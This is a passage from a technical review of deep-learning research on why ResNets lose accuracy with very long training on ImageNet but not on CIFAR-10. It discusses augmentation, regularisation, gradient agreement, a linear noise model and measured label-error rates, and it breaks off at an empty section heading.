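Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured what repetition costs. They trained pairs of networks with the same design, settings and number of updates. One network reused a fixed training set, which they called the "Real World". The other received new images at every update, the "Ideal World", so it could gain nothing by memorising. The test error of the first network then splits into two parts:

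test error with reused images = test error with fresh images + gap.

Fresh images normally keep improving a network. So if a network that reuses its images starts to get worse, the gap must be growing.

The gap was measured in soft error, which is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. Unlike cross-entropy loss, soft error cannot exceed 1 on any image, so a few very confident mistakes cannot dominate the average.

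CIFAR-10 is too small for this experiment, since matching 100 epochs requires 5 million different images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore built CIFAR-5m, a dataset of 6 million artificial images generated by a model of CIFAR-10 and labelled by a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. A wide ResNet trained on 50,000 of these images classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the artificial images are fairly close to the real ones.

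A range of standard networks trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs had very similar soft errors on new images to networks that processed 5 million images once each. This held for starting learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Among 500 randomly generated convolutional networks, the results of the two kinds of training were often within 3 percentage points of each other.

A second comparison used real photographs from ImageNet, limited to two classes, hunting dogs and birds. One network of each pair trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs. The other trained for just under eight epochs on all 155,000 available images, which were too few to avoid repetition entirely. The results within each pair were again close.

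So repeating images up to about 100 times does a network little harm on these tasks, which agrees with the flat CIFAR-10 curve. The experiments are weaker evidence about full ImageNet, partly because telling dogs from birds is far easier than telling apart 120 breeds of dog. Also, a classifier labelled CIFAR-5m, so the labelling mistakes should follow patterns that another network can learn, whereas random mistakes can only be memorised. Nakkiran and colleagues also stopped each comparison once the training error of the network with reused images fell below 1%, and they warn that the gap between the two networks can be large when test error falls and then rises, which is the pattern at issue on ImageNet. An exact test there would need 115 million different labelled images to match 90 epochs, and 641 million to match 500.

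The same experiments support the earlier caution about loss curves. ResNet-18s trained on reused CIFAR-5m images had far higher test loss than those trained on fresh images, but similar soft error.

In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, data augmentation barely changed the results when the network trained on fresh images. When images were reused, augmentation delayed the point at which the network had fitted them, so it could keep improving for longer before it ran out of errors to correct.

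### Making a single image harder to memorise

The standard augmentation for CIFAR-10 is *padded cropping*. Kaiming He and colleagues added four pixels to each side of an image, cut out a random 32×32 square and mirrored it half the time. With mirroring, the 81 possible positions of the square give 162 versions of each image. A network trained for 200 epochs receives about 115 of them on average, most only once or twice.

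ImageNet recipes usually use *random-resized cropping*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives typical settings: the program selects a region covering 8% to 100% of the image, resizes it to 224×224 pixels, and mirrors it with probability 0.5. Because each image has so many possible versions, the network can memorise an image's label only from features that appear in most of its crops. A small crop can also miss the labelled object, so cropping adds some label noise.

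If Wen and colleagues used these customary methods, their ImageNet network was trained with stronger augmentation than their CIFAR-10 network and still got worse. Weak augmentation is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast, as the runs of Papyan and colleagues already suggested.

*Mixup* blends two training images and their labels:

new image = λ × (image 1) + (1 − λ) × (image 2),

new label = λ × (label 1) + (1 − λ) × (label 2).

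*Mixup* blends pairs of training images and their labels, using a weight λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each image reappears with different partners and different target labels, so the network has no fixed label to memorise for it. *CutMix* pastes a rectangle from one image into another and combines their labels.

*Label smoothing* changes only the target. With the usual strength of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target probability is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9001, not 1. If the network raises that probability to 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly, its loss rises from 1.01 to 1.38. With smoothing, ever more extreme predictions no longer keep lowering the loss, but the network can still memorise which class an image belongs to.

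Weight decay penalises large weights. To label one odd image differently from its near neighbours, a network generally has to respond strongly to small details, which tends to require large weights.

Haase-Schütz, Stal and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Label Improvement*, provide evidence that augmentation can keep a ResNet from fitting wrong labels. They gave between 30% and 90% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels, trained a 32-layer ResNet, replaced the labels with the network's predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on the new labels. This can only work if the predictions are more accurate than the labels they replace, so with 40% of the labels wrong, the network has to be right more than 60% of the time.

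Without augmentation, the ResNet "easily overfits the noisy training data", and the relabelling method failed at most noise levels because the network's predictions on clean images were less accurate than the labels it was trained on. With augmentation, the method beat a rival when 30% to 70% of the labels were wrong. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns accuracy after relabelling and not the share of wrong labels the network had fitted. But relabelling could not have worked if the network had simply reproduced the wrong labels.

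Blocking memorisation does not always improve generalisation. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and trucks. Weight decay strong enough to stop the network fitting all 80 lowered its validation accuracy below that of a network with no protection against memorisation, while augmentation gave a modest gain. The experiment is tiny, but it illustrates how, in general, a penalty that stops a network from memorising can also stop it from learning things that would help on new images.

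### Long ImageNet schedules that keep helping

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, looked for the best way to train an unmodified ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They combined random-resized cropping, mixup and CutMix with RandAugment, which applies random distortions such as changes in contrast or sharpness. They published one recipe for each of three training lengths.

| Epochs | Original validation labels | ReaL labels | New test images from Recht and colleagues |
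|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.1% | 84.5% | 66.1% |
| 300 | 79.8% | 85.4% | 67.9% |
| 600 | 80.4% | 85.7% | 68.7% |

Accuracy rose with training length on all three measures, whereas Beyer and colleagues had found that the same network lost accuracy between 270 and 900 epochs. Over 10 runs of each recipe, accuracy averaged 79.68% at 300 epochs and 80.24% at 600, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.14 points, so the gain is too large to be luck.

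These recipes differ in more than length. The 100-epoch networks trained on smaller images (160×160 pixels), and the 600-epoch recipe adds label smoothing and stronger mixup. Wightman and colleagues deliberately used more regularisation (measures that limit how closely a network fits its training data) on longer schedules. They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which may suit images containing several objects.

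Two of their alternative recipes are closer to the 500-epoch run, because they use cross-entropy and the same basic optimiser. After 800 epochs, ResNet-50 reached 79.8% accuracy with one and 80.0% with the other. Accuracy was roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points lower when training stopped at 600 epochs, so longer training still helped slightly, well past the point where Wen and colleagues found a decline. Weight decay was only 0.00001 in both recipes, a tenth of its value in the 500-epoch run. Evidently, weak weight decay is not enough to cause a decline when a network has plenty of other regularisation.

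Bello and colleagues' ResNet-200 lost accuracy when they lengthened its training to 350 epochs. They then added the same kinds of regularisation to it one at a time.

| Cumulative change, all at 350 epochs | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Longer schedule only | 78.8% |
| Averaging the weights over recent updates | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random blocks during training) | 80.6% |
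| RandAugment | 81.0% |
| Dropout (switching off random features during training) | 80.7% |
| Lower weight decay | 82.2% |

Accuracy rose by 3.4 points over the course of the table, with the images, labels, network and number of epochs unchanged. Lengthening the schedule had lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. Adding dropout reduced accuracy at first because the network was by then over-regularised, but reducing weight decay more than made up for the loss. Bello and colleagues concluded that longer training helps only with regularisation, although they did not train the fully regularised network for 90 epochs to measure how much the extra epochs contributed.

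A decline on ImageNet is therefore not inevitable. These networks improved over hundreds of epochs, even though they trained on the same photographs, with the same wrong and incomplete labels, as the networks that got worse. Any explanation of the decline based on the data has to account for this improvement.

But these results do not show that a ResNet can memorise ImageNet without harm. Mixup and heavy distortion make individual labels very hard to fit, so the networks probably avoided the damage by memorising less. This is compatible with the view that fitting ImageNet's labels causes the harm. CIFAR-10 still differs, because ResNet-18 fitted every label there harmlessly under a simple recipe. The recipe seems to control how much of ImageNet a network memorises, but something else must explain why memorising does more harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

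Longer training helped larger ResNets less when Wightman and colleagues applied their 300-epoch and 600-epoch recipes to other designs without adjusting them. Compared with the 300-epoch recipe, the 600-epoch recipe raised accuracy by 0.9 points for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, 0.6 for ResNet-50, and 0.2 for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. It lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 83.3% for a modified 269-layer ResNet, which has about 80 parameters per training image, four times as many as ResNet-50. Bello and colleagues found that widening a ResNet sometimes reduced its accuracy at 350 epochs, even when they increased the regularisation, and suspected that the added parameters were the cause.

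The networks with more parameters benefited less from long training, which doesn't fit well with an explanation based on too few parameters per image. The reason may only be that a larger network fits difficult images sooner, so the same regularisation restrains it less. In support of this, Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 81.8% to 82.4% on the 300-epoch schedule by strengthening RandAugment, mixup and stochastic depth.

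## Why shared patterns are learned before exceptions

Networks fit patterns that many images share before they fit images that break those patterns, so any harm from memorising the exceptions comes late in training. This can explain why a ResNet that trains too long on ImageNet improves before it gets worse. It is less clear whether it also explains why training too long does more harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

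### Real data and noise

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise, which a network can only memorise. The noise was either random labels or random pixels in place of the images. The experiments used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, but no ResNets.

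In one experiment, a fully connected network was trained for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points, and the share of runs that misclassified each of 1,000 examples was recorded. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random pixels, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would produce. If the network had memorised each real example separately, those examples would also have been about equally difficult, so it must have been using patterns that some of them fit better than others.

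They also estimated how complicated the learned rule was. For each validation image, they searched for a nearly identical image, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, that the network classified differently. The more images have such a neighbour, the denser the network's class boundaries are near the data. Networks trained on noise had more images with such neighbours, and the number grew during training. When only some of the labels were random, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, and the boundaries became much denser as it fitted the rest.

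The same order appears when researchers use memorisation scores, which compare networks trained with and without an image. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues found in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* that networks tend to learn images with low scores early and those with high scores late. But memorising may not begin at a distinct moment. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) concludes that networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, but learn the difficult ones more slowly.

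### How gradients add up

The claim that networks learn "simple" patterns first doesn't explain what makes a pattern simple. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) proposed an explanation based on how training combines examples, and tested it on handwritten digits. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) developed the idea and measured it in a ResNet.

The gradient of an image's loss gives the direction in which to change the parameters to alter that loss fastest. With m images, gradients g₁ to gₘ and learning rate η, each update is

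new θ = θ − η × (g₁ + … + gₘ)/m.

When the same parameter change would reduce the loss on many images, their gradients add up and the parameters move a long way in that direction. A change that helps only one of m images gets 1/m of the weight, and opposing gradients cancel. Removing one image hardly affects a change that helps many others, so such changes should also help on new images. A change that helps only one image disappears if that image is removed, which makes it memorisation in the sense used here.

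Once the network fits the typical images, their gradients shrink towards zero. The exceptions then contribute most of the average gradient, so the updates increasingly fit the network to them.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement with

α = ‖average of gᵢ‖² / average of ‖gᵢ‖².

The numerator is proportional to the drop in average loss from one small shared step. The denominator is proportional to the drop if each image could have its own step. α is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/m if they are all at right angles, so mα can be read as the number of images that a step on an average image helps, including that image.

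They illustrate this with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one that it shares with the others. The table gives each example's vote at the start of training, meaning its gradient with the sign reversed. The first four numbers are for the individual features and the last is for the shared one. The right-hand column adds a mislabelled example to their case.

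| Example | All labels correct | Example 4 mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −1, −1) |
| Average | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, −¼, ½) |
| α | (5/4)/2 = 5/8 | (1/2)/2 = 1/4 |
| mα | 2.5 | 1 |

With correct labels, the average gradient is four times as large for the shared feature as for any individual one. With one wrong label, it is only twice as large, and mα falls to 1, its value when examples have nothing in common. But the mislabelled example actually conflicts with the others, so the first small step lowers the loss on each correctly labelled example by 0.75η and raises the loss on the mislabelled one by 0.25η.

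When trained with squared-error loss and very small steps, this model at first gives the mislabelled example its true label. By the time it switches to the wrong label, the weight on the shared feature has reached 78% of its final value. The model then fits the exception almost entirely through that example's own feature.

The wrong label still makes the model worse on new examples, where it can use only the shared weight, because that weight ends at 0.4 instead of 0.8. But the weight rises steadily to 0.4 and never falls, so the model's predictions on new examples do not deteriorate during training. Learning the shared pattern before the exception therefore does not by itself explain a late decline in those predictions.

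### Measurements on ImageNet

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a copy in which random pixels replaced every photograph. Both networks used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and both reached nearly perfect training accuracy. On the real photographs, mα, measured on 50,000 images, started near 1, climbed to about 40 within a few epochs, stayed around 20 while most of the loss disappeared, and then returned to about 1. On random pixels, it followed a similar path but mostly stayed below 5.

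In another run, the photographs were unchanged but half of them had random labels. The gradients of the correctly labelled images were more similar to one another than those of the randomly labelled images, and the network learned the correctly labelled images much faster.

Chatterjee and Zielinski call mα for the whole network a blunt instrument because averaging across layers can mislead. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, it reached 40 even on random pixels, though it went more than twice as high on real photographs. In the first layer, gradients from different random images were almost at right angles to each other, but later layers treated the images more alike and raised the average.

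*Weak and Strong Gradient Directions* (Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee, 2020) changed the training procedure to test whether agreement between gradients causes generalisation or only correlates with it. For each parameter, the usual gradient was replaced with the median of the gradients from the three most recent batches, which usually excludes a change that only one batch supports. On ImageNet with half the labels random, a ResNet-18 trained this way fitted the correctly labelled images but not the others, whereas ordinary training fitted both.

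In a similar experiment, a ResNet-32 was trained on CIFAR-10 with the most extreme gradients in each batch clipped. Light clipping narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy while test accuracy stayed about the same. When the labels were entirely random, light clipping stopped the network from learning its training set at all. Networks therefore memorise through weak gradient directions on both datasets.

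Natural images also vary in how hard they are to learn. Zielinski and Krishnan's team trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet to 50% training accuracy eight times from different starting points. All eight runs still misclassified about 422,000 of the same images, a third of the training set. If each run had misclassified a random half of the images, the eight runs would have had only about 5,000 errors in common. Training with the median fitted 61% of the 422,000 images, compared with 99% of the images that every run had learned early.

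Images learned early seem to be easy because of the other images in the training set. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a network on a single image at a time, early-learned images took about as many steps to fit as late-learned ones. The early-learned images were faster only when many of them were in the training set together. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, likewise found that every layer learns preferentially from examples that share features.

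Zielinski and colleagues' result with ImageNet's original labels fits poorly with the contrast between the datasets. ResNet-18's test accuracy rose and then stayed flat, even though the network fitted every training image within 90 epochs. Accuracy peaked and then fell only when they randomised some of the labels, and it fell further when they randomised more. They trained the network without augmentation or weight decay, and it had about nine parameters per training image, less than half as many as ResNet-50.

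This ImageNet result matches the pattern that Wen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, but they reported the opposite for ImageNet. The two ImageNet results can be reconciled, because 90 epochs is much shorter than 500 and a one-point decline, like that of Papyan and colleagues' ResNet-152, would be hard to see on a plot of the whole run. Still, the result here means that a ResNet can fit all of ImageNet's labels without a large immediate loss of accuracy.

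### Signal, noise and the best time to stop

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out how much harm late training does in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A linear "teacher" with random weights labels random inputs, and random noise corrupts its answers. A linear "student" then trains repeatedly on a fixed set of these examples. The signal-to-noise ratio is

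SNR = σ_w² / σ_ε²,

where σ_w² is the variance of the teacher's weights and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise.

The student's inputs vary along N independent directions. Let λᵢ be the strength of direction i in the training data and τ a constant that sets the speed of training. If the student starts with all its weights at zero, its expected error on new examples at time t is

E(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ σ_w² e^(−2λᵢt/τ) + (σ_ε²/λᵢ)(1 − e^(−λᵢt/τ))² ] + σ_ε².

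The first term in the brackets is what the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks with training. The second is the noise the student has fitted, which grows from zero. The last term, σ_ε², is the noise in the new answers, which no student can predict.

Both terms change at a speed set by λᵢ, so the student learns strong directions first. Weak directions come later, and they also absorb the most noise, because the second term approaches σ_ε²/λᵢ. This is why harm arrives late in the model. For a single direction, the best time to stop and the cost of never stopping are

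best time = (τ/λ) × ln(1 + λ × SNR),

final error / lowest error = 1 + 1/(λ × SNR),

leaving out the unavoidable σ_ε². With σ_w² = 1, this gives:

| SNR | λ | Best time to stop, in units of τ | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 10.0 |

Training the same student indefinitely therefore barely harms its test performance if the data are clean, but it performs badly if they are noisy. If ImageNet has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than CIFAR-10, the model produces the contrast that Wen and colleagues reported. However, the ratio is an input to the formula, and it has no agreed equivalent for photographs with class labels.

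The harm from overtraining also depends on the number of parameters. Advani and Saxe found that it is greatest when there are as many parameters as examples, because the data then contain many directions that are weak but not absent. Absent directions do no such harm, since the student's weights never move along them. With random inputs, the weakest direction present has λ = 0.60 at 20 parameters per example (the ratio for ResNet-50 on ImageNet) and λ = 0.87 at 223 (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10). At an SNR of 10, endless training would raise the error along that direction by 17% and 11% respectively. The difference in parameters per image therefore has only a modest effect in this model, and a large contrast would have to come from noise. These percentages are not forecasts for a ResNet, because real photographs are far less uniform than random inputs and probably contain many more weak directions.

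### What wrong labels change inside a ResNet

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, followed the gradients of individual images while ResNet-18 memorised wrong labels on CIFAR-10. They considered only the final layer, where an image's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. After subtracting the average gradient, they measured how many directions the rest spread over. If p_k is the share of the total variation along direction k, then

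effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

The effective rank is 5 when variation is spread evenly over five directions. In the experiments, the effective rank rose as the network began to fit wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. The peak was higher when more labels were wrong.

| Wrong labels | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank | 28.9 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 97.1 |

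To find which images were responsible, Bathula and Joshi removed them one at a time and recalculated the rank. When half the labels were wrong, mislabelled images made up 95 of the 100 largest contributors on average. The result also held for human labelling mistakes, which they tested with CIFAR-10N, a dataset in which several people relabelled each CIFAR-10 image. They used the version that keeps a wrong label if any of those people gave one. About 40% of the images in this version had wrong labels, but they made up 94% of the top 100.

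The measurements are consistent with the voting account, in which each wrong label moves the parameters in its own direction. They may also distinguish mislabelled images from difficult ones, since correctly labelled images with high loss contributed almost nothing to the rank. But the network had already memorised the mislabelled images, while the difficult images still had high loss, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a network memorises a rare image with a correct label.

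Memorising wrong labels does not erase what the network learned earlier. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly random labels until the networks had fitted the labels or reached 500 epochs. Instead of using each network's own predictions, they then built a simple classifier from the outputs of one of its layers. For each class, the classifier finds the main directions along which the layer's outputs vary for training images with that label, including those labelled wrongly. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the layer's output for that image.

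For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they redrew between 20% and 80% of the labels at random. The best layer's classifier then compared with the network's own test accuracy as follows:

| Labels redrawn | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in accuracy | −0.4% | +20% | +67% | +119% |

These are relative gains, so a 119% gain would take a network from 30% accuracy to about 66%. The classifier had no access to the true labels. Heavy label noise therefore harms how the network turns its features into an answer more than it harms the features themselves. At 20% noise, the level closest to that of an ordinary dataset, the classifier gave no gain. The networks also trained without batch normalisation, a standard part of a ResNet that rescales each layer's outputs, so their baseline accuracy was lower than usual.

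### Does learning order predict the contrast?

Learning order predicts that a network will fit exceptions late on both datasets, but not how much damage fitting them will do. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that even when training continues to the end, the gradients of mislabelled images are too weak to interfere much with those of correctly labelled ones. This is consistent with the flat curves on CIFAR-10, but on its own it would also predict a flat curve on ImageNet.

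Zielinski and colleagues suggested that declines occur because some wrong labels agree by accident, so the network learns a false pattern from them and applies it to new images. On ImageNet the agreement need not be accidental, because the labelling process repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake. But a mistake common to hundreds of images is itself a shared pattern, so the network should learn it early. Harm late in training would have to come from mistakes shared by only a few images, enough to affect new images but too few for the network to learn early. ImageNet, with 1,000 closely related classes, plausibly has more of these mistakes than CIFAR-10, but none of the experiments above counted them.

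A direct test would compare training gradients with gradients on new images. For a small update,

change in validation loss ≈ −η × (average training gradient) · (average validation gradient).

The experimenter uses the validation images only for measurement. The update also helps on new images if the product is positive, and hurts if it is negative. The average training gradient is a sum over images, so the experimenter could split the product into contributions from mislabelled images, images with several objects, rare but correctly labelled images, and the rest. This would require the same ResNet and training recipe on both datasets, equal numbers of images per class, and a sample of training images with human-checked labels. Soft error would again be a better measure than cross-entropy.

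If label noise causes the contrast between the datasets, the contribution from mislabelled images should turn clearly negative on ImageNet around the epoch when validation performance peaks, and stay near zero on CIFAR-10. If most of the negative contribution comes from rare, correctly labelled images instead, something other than label noise explains the contrast. Comparing effective ranks would be less informative, because the final layer has about 5,000 parameters in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two million in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so gradients can spread across far more dimensions on ImageNet regardless of label quality.

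An experiment using Ketha and Ramaswamy's method would take less compute. One could build one classifier on the features of a ResNet-50 from the end of a 500-epoch ImageNet run, and another on the features of the same network at its best epoch. If the two classifiers performed equally well, late training would have damaged only the final step from features to labels. If the classifier from the end of the run did worse, the features would have deteriorated.

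## Label errors in the two datasets, and what happens when they are added or removed

If label noise causes the contrast, ImageNet should have many more bad labels than CIFAR-10. Adding bad labels to CIFAR-10 should make a ResNet deteriorate, and removing them from ImageNet should stop the decline there. The experiments mostly support these predictions, but the removal experiments are flawed because their filters also discard hard images that are correctly labelled.

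### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used the same procedure to look for label errors in CIFAR-10's test set and ImageNet's validation set. For each image, a network that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every class. They used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many images, starting with those whose given label looked least likely compared with the best alternative. Five paid workers examined each flagged image and chose the given label, the network's alternative, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it on its own.

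| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images checked by workers | 275 | 5,440 |
| Given label upheld | 221 | 2,524 |
| Most workers chose the alternative | 18 (0.18%) | 1,428 (2.86%) |
| Most workers chose both labels | 0 | 597 (1.19%) |
| Most workers chose neither | 4 (0.04%) | 293 (0.59%) |
| No majority | 32 (0.32%) | 598 (1.20%) |
| All errors | 54 (0.54%) | 2,916 (5.83%) |

The percentages are shares of the whole evaluation set. ImageNet's error rate is 11 times that of CIFAR-10, and its rate of clear mistakes, where most workers agreed on a replacement, is 16 times as high. Both rates are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images that the procedure did not flag, including any where the network predicted the same wrong label.

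The 597 ImageNet images with two accepted labels are labelled correctly but incompletely. If they are not counted as errors, ImageNet's label error rate is 4.6%. CIFAR-10 has no such images, as one would expect, since its ten classes are mutually exclusive.

These rates are for evaluation images, but a network memorises training labels. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three paid workers relabel each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This produced CIFAR-10N, the dataset that Bathula and Joshi used. A single worker disagreed with the original label about 18% of the time, and the majority vote disagreed 9.03% of the time. Most of these disagreements were the workers' mistakes, since 32×32 photographs are hard to read and workers often confused trucks with automobiles.

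The images on which all three workers agreed with each other but not with the original label are more informative. In the published figures, all three workers chose the same label for 60.27% of the images and matched the original label for 59.79%, which leaves 0.48%, or about 240 images. This is only a rough estimate of the label error rate, because three workers can make the same mistake and one careless worker can hide a real error. But it is close to the 0.54% that Northcutt and colleagues found in the test set.

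Beyer and colleagues expected ImageNet's training and validation labels to be similarly noisy because the same process produced both. The noise rates could still differ, since *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) lists a shift between the two sets among ImageNet's known problems.

Beyer and colleagues arrived at a higher figure for ImageNet. Of the 46,837 validation images with at least one ReaL label, 90.02% had an original label that was among the ReaL labels. The other 4,700 or so, plus the 3,163 images with no ReaL label, make up 15.7% of the validation set.

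Some of those rejections must be annotators' mistakes. The annotators were not experts, and they were told to accept a label only if they were 95% sure of it. Beyer's team had five computer vision experts label 256 images as a standard, and a simple majority vote of the ordinary annotators missed 28% of the labels the experts accepted. The team therefore used a method that weights annotators by their estimated reliability, which did better. For animals, they also counted the original label as a sixth vote, because telling similar species apart often takes expertise. The true share of wrong labels on ImageNet is probably between 4.6% and 15.7%, at least eight times the share on CIFAR-10.

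### Images with more than one correct label

Beyer and colleagues found that about 29% of the images they re-annotated contained objects from several ImageNet classes or belonged to a class with a synonym. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", so some images have no single correct label.

The 29% must refer to the 24,889 images that went to human annotators. If it referred to all 46,837 images with ReaL labels, those images would have at least 13,583 labels beyond one each, but they have only 10,716 (57,553 labels in total). So about one validation image in seven appears to have more than one correct label. The share may be higher, because the remaining images kept their original label without a human check after six classifiers agreed with it. Classifiers can agree on one object in a picture that also contains others.

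Incomplete labels are therefore at least as common on ImageNet as wrong ones. They could harm a network in a different way. If a photograph of a desk and a monitor is labelled "desk", cross-entropy loss penalises the network for any probability it gives to "monitor". To fit that label with high confidence, the network has to learn which of the two objects the labelling process picked. Sometimes the choice follows a pattern that the network can learn from other images, but otherwise it can only memorise the label.

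Researchers are still revising their estimates of ImageNet's label errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports new labels for 625 of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators listed every ImageNet object in each image, with a network's 20 best guesses shown as reminders, and found that about 5% of the images showed nothing from any ImageNet class. A few months later, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* presented ReImageNet, a relabelled validation set with multiple labels, boxes around the objects and revised class definitions. Changing a class's definition can make a label right or wrong, so ImageNet has no single error rate. None of the recent work brings the estimate anywhere near CIFAR-10's half a percent.

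### Networks learn some of the mistakes

Many of ImageNet's label errors follow patterns. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 pretrained networks on the validation images whose labels the workers had corrected. The networks that most often matched the original, wrong labels tended to do worst on the corrected labels. None of the networks had trained on the validation images, so they could match a wrong label only by learning a pattern that also occurs in the training labels.

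Larger networks learned these patterns better. ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-18 on the full validation set, but ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. This gives some support to the earlier guess that long-trained networks lost more accuracy on the ReaL labels because they had learned the labelling habits, although the comparison is between networks of different sizes rather than between earlier and later epochs of one network.

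The network would predict patterned mistakes of this sort even for an image it had never trained on, so they are not label memorisation in the sense used here. The common ones should lower accuracy from early in training, which makes them a poor explanation for a late decline.

### Adding wrong labels

Wen and colleagues randomly flipped CIFAR-10's training labels, with probabilities from 10% to 60%, and trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on each version. They used the same recipe that had produced a flat curve on the original labels. This time validation accuracy rose and then fell, and it fell more sharply when more labels were wrong.

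This comparison is much better controlled than the one between the two datasets, because the images, the network and the training recipe all stayed the same. The labels must therefore have caused the decline. Other groups found a similar decline in other ResNets. In *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels mixed in, and its test accuracy fell late in training. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) saw a similar fall in a ResNet-34 trained with 40% of the labels corrupted.

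The experiment shows that label noise is enough to cause deterioration, but it used more noise than was measured in either dataset. The lowest level, 10%, is about 18 times CIFAR-10's own error rate and well above the 5.83% measured on ImageNet. A run with 3% to 6% of labels flipped would be more relevant, particularly if it continued for 500 epochs.

In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues divided these runs into three phases. Training and validation accuracy first rise together, then both fluctuate with little progress, and finally training accuracy rises while validation accuracy falls. They conjectured that the network first fits the data "at the macroscopic level", then drifts until it reaches a position from which it can fit the exceptions one by one. The learning rate offers a simpler explanation for at least part of this. On a 200-epoch cosine schedule starting at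 0.1, the rate is still 0.05 halfway through, which is high enough to keep disturbing what the network has memorised. It falls below 0.01 only around epoch 160. The final phase may begin when the learning rate becomes low enough for the network to keep individual labels memorised.

On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with random ones and trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. They also tested a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for two randomly altered versions of the same image. The penalty does not use the labels, and it discourages the abrupt changes in prediction that a network needs to memorise exceptions.

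| Labels replaced | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Top-1 error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.45% | 6.78% | 23.27% |
| 20% | 26.41% | 8.62% | 24.83% |
| 40% | 29.79% | 10.58% | 26.81% |

Top-1 error is the ordinary kind. Top-5 error counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the network's five most likely classes.

Replacing a fifth of the labels lowered accuracy by three percentage points, or about 0.15 points for each percent of labels. If ImageNet's own label errors were equally harmful, a 5.83% label error rate would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points over a normal 90-epoch run. This crude extrapolation implies a modest effect. The experiment does not show whether accuracy peaked and then fell, because the published results give only one error figure per run. Ninety epochs is also too short for the decline at issue.

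The penalty recovered 1.6 points at 20% noise and 3.0 points at 40%, but only 0.2 points with the original labels. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a method that gradually replaces suspect labels. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 69.5% to 71.5% with 40% of ImageNet's labels corrupted, and from 76.8% to 77.2% with none corrupted. ImageNet's own errors may do little harm in a training run of ordinary length, or they may differ so much from random errors that methods designed for random noise can't correct them.

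### Early stopping does not undo the damage

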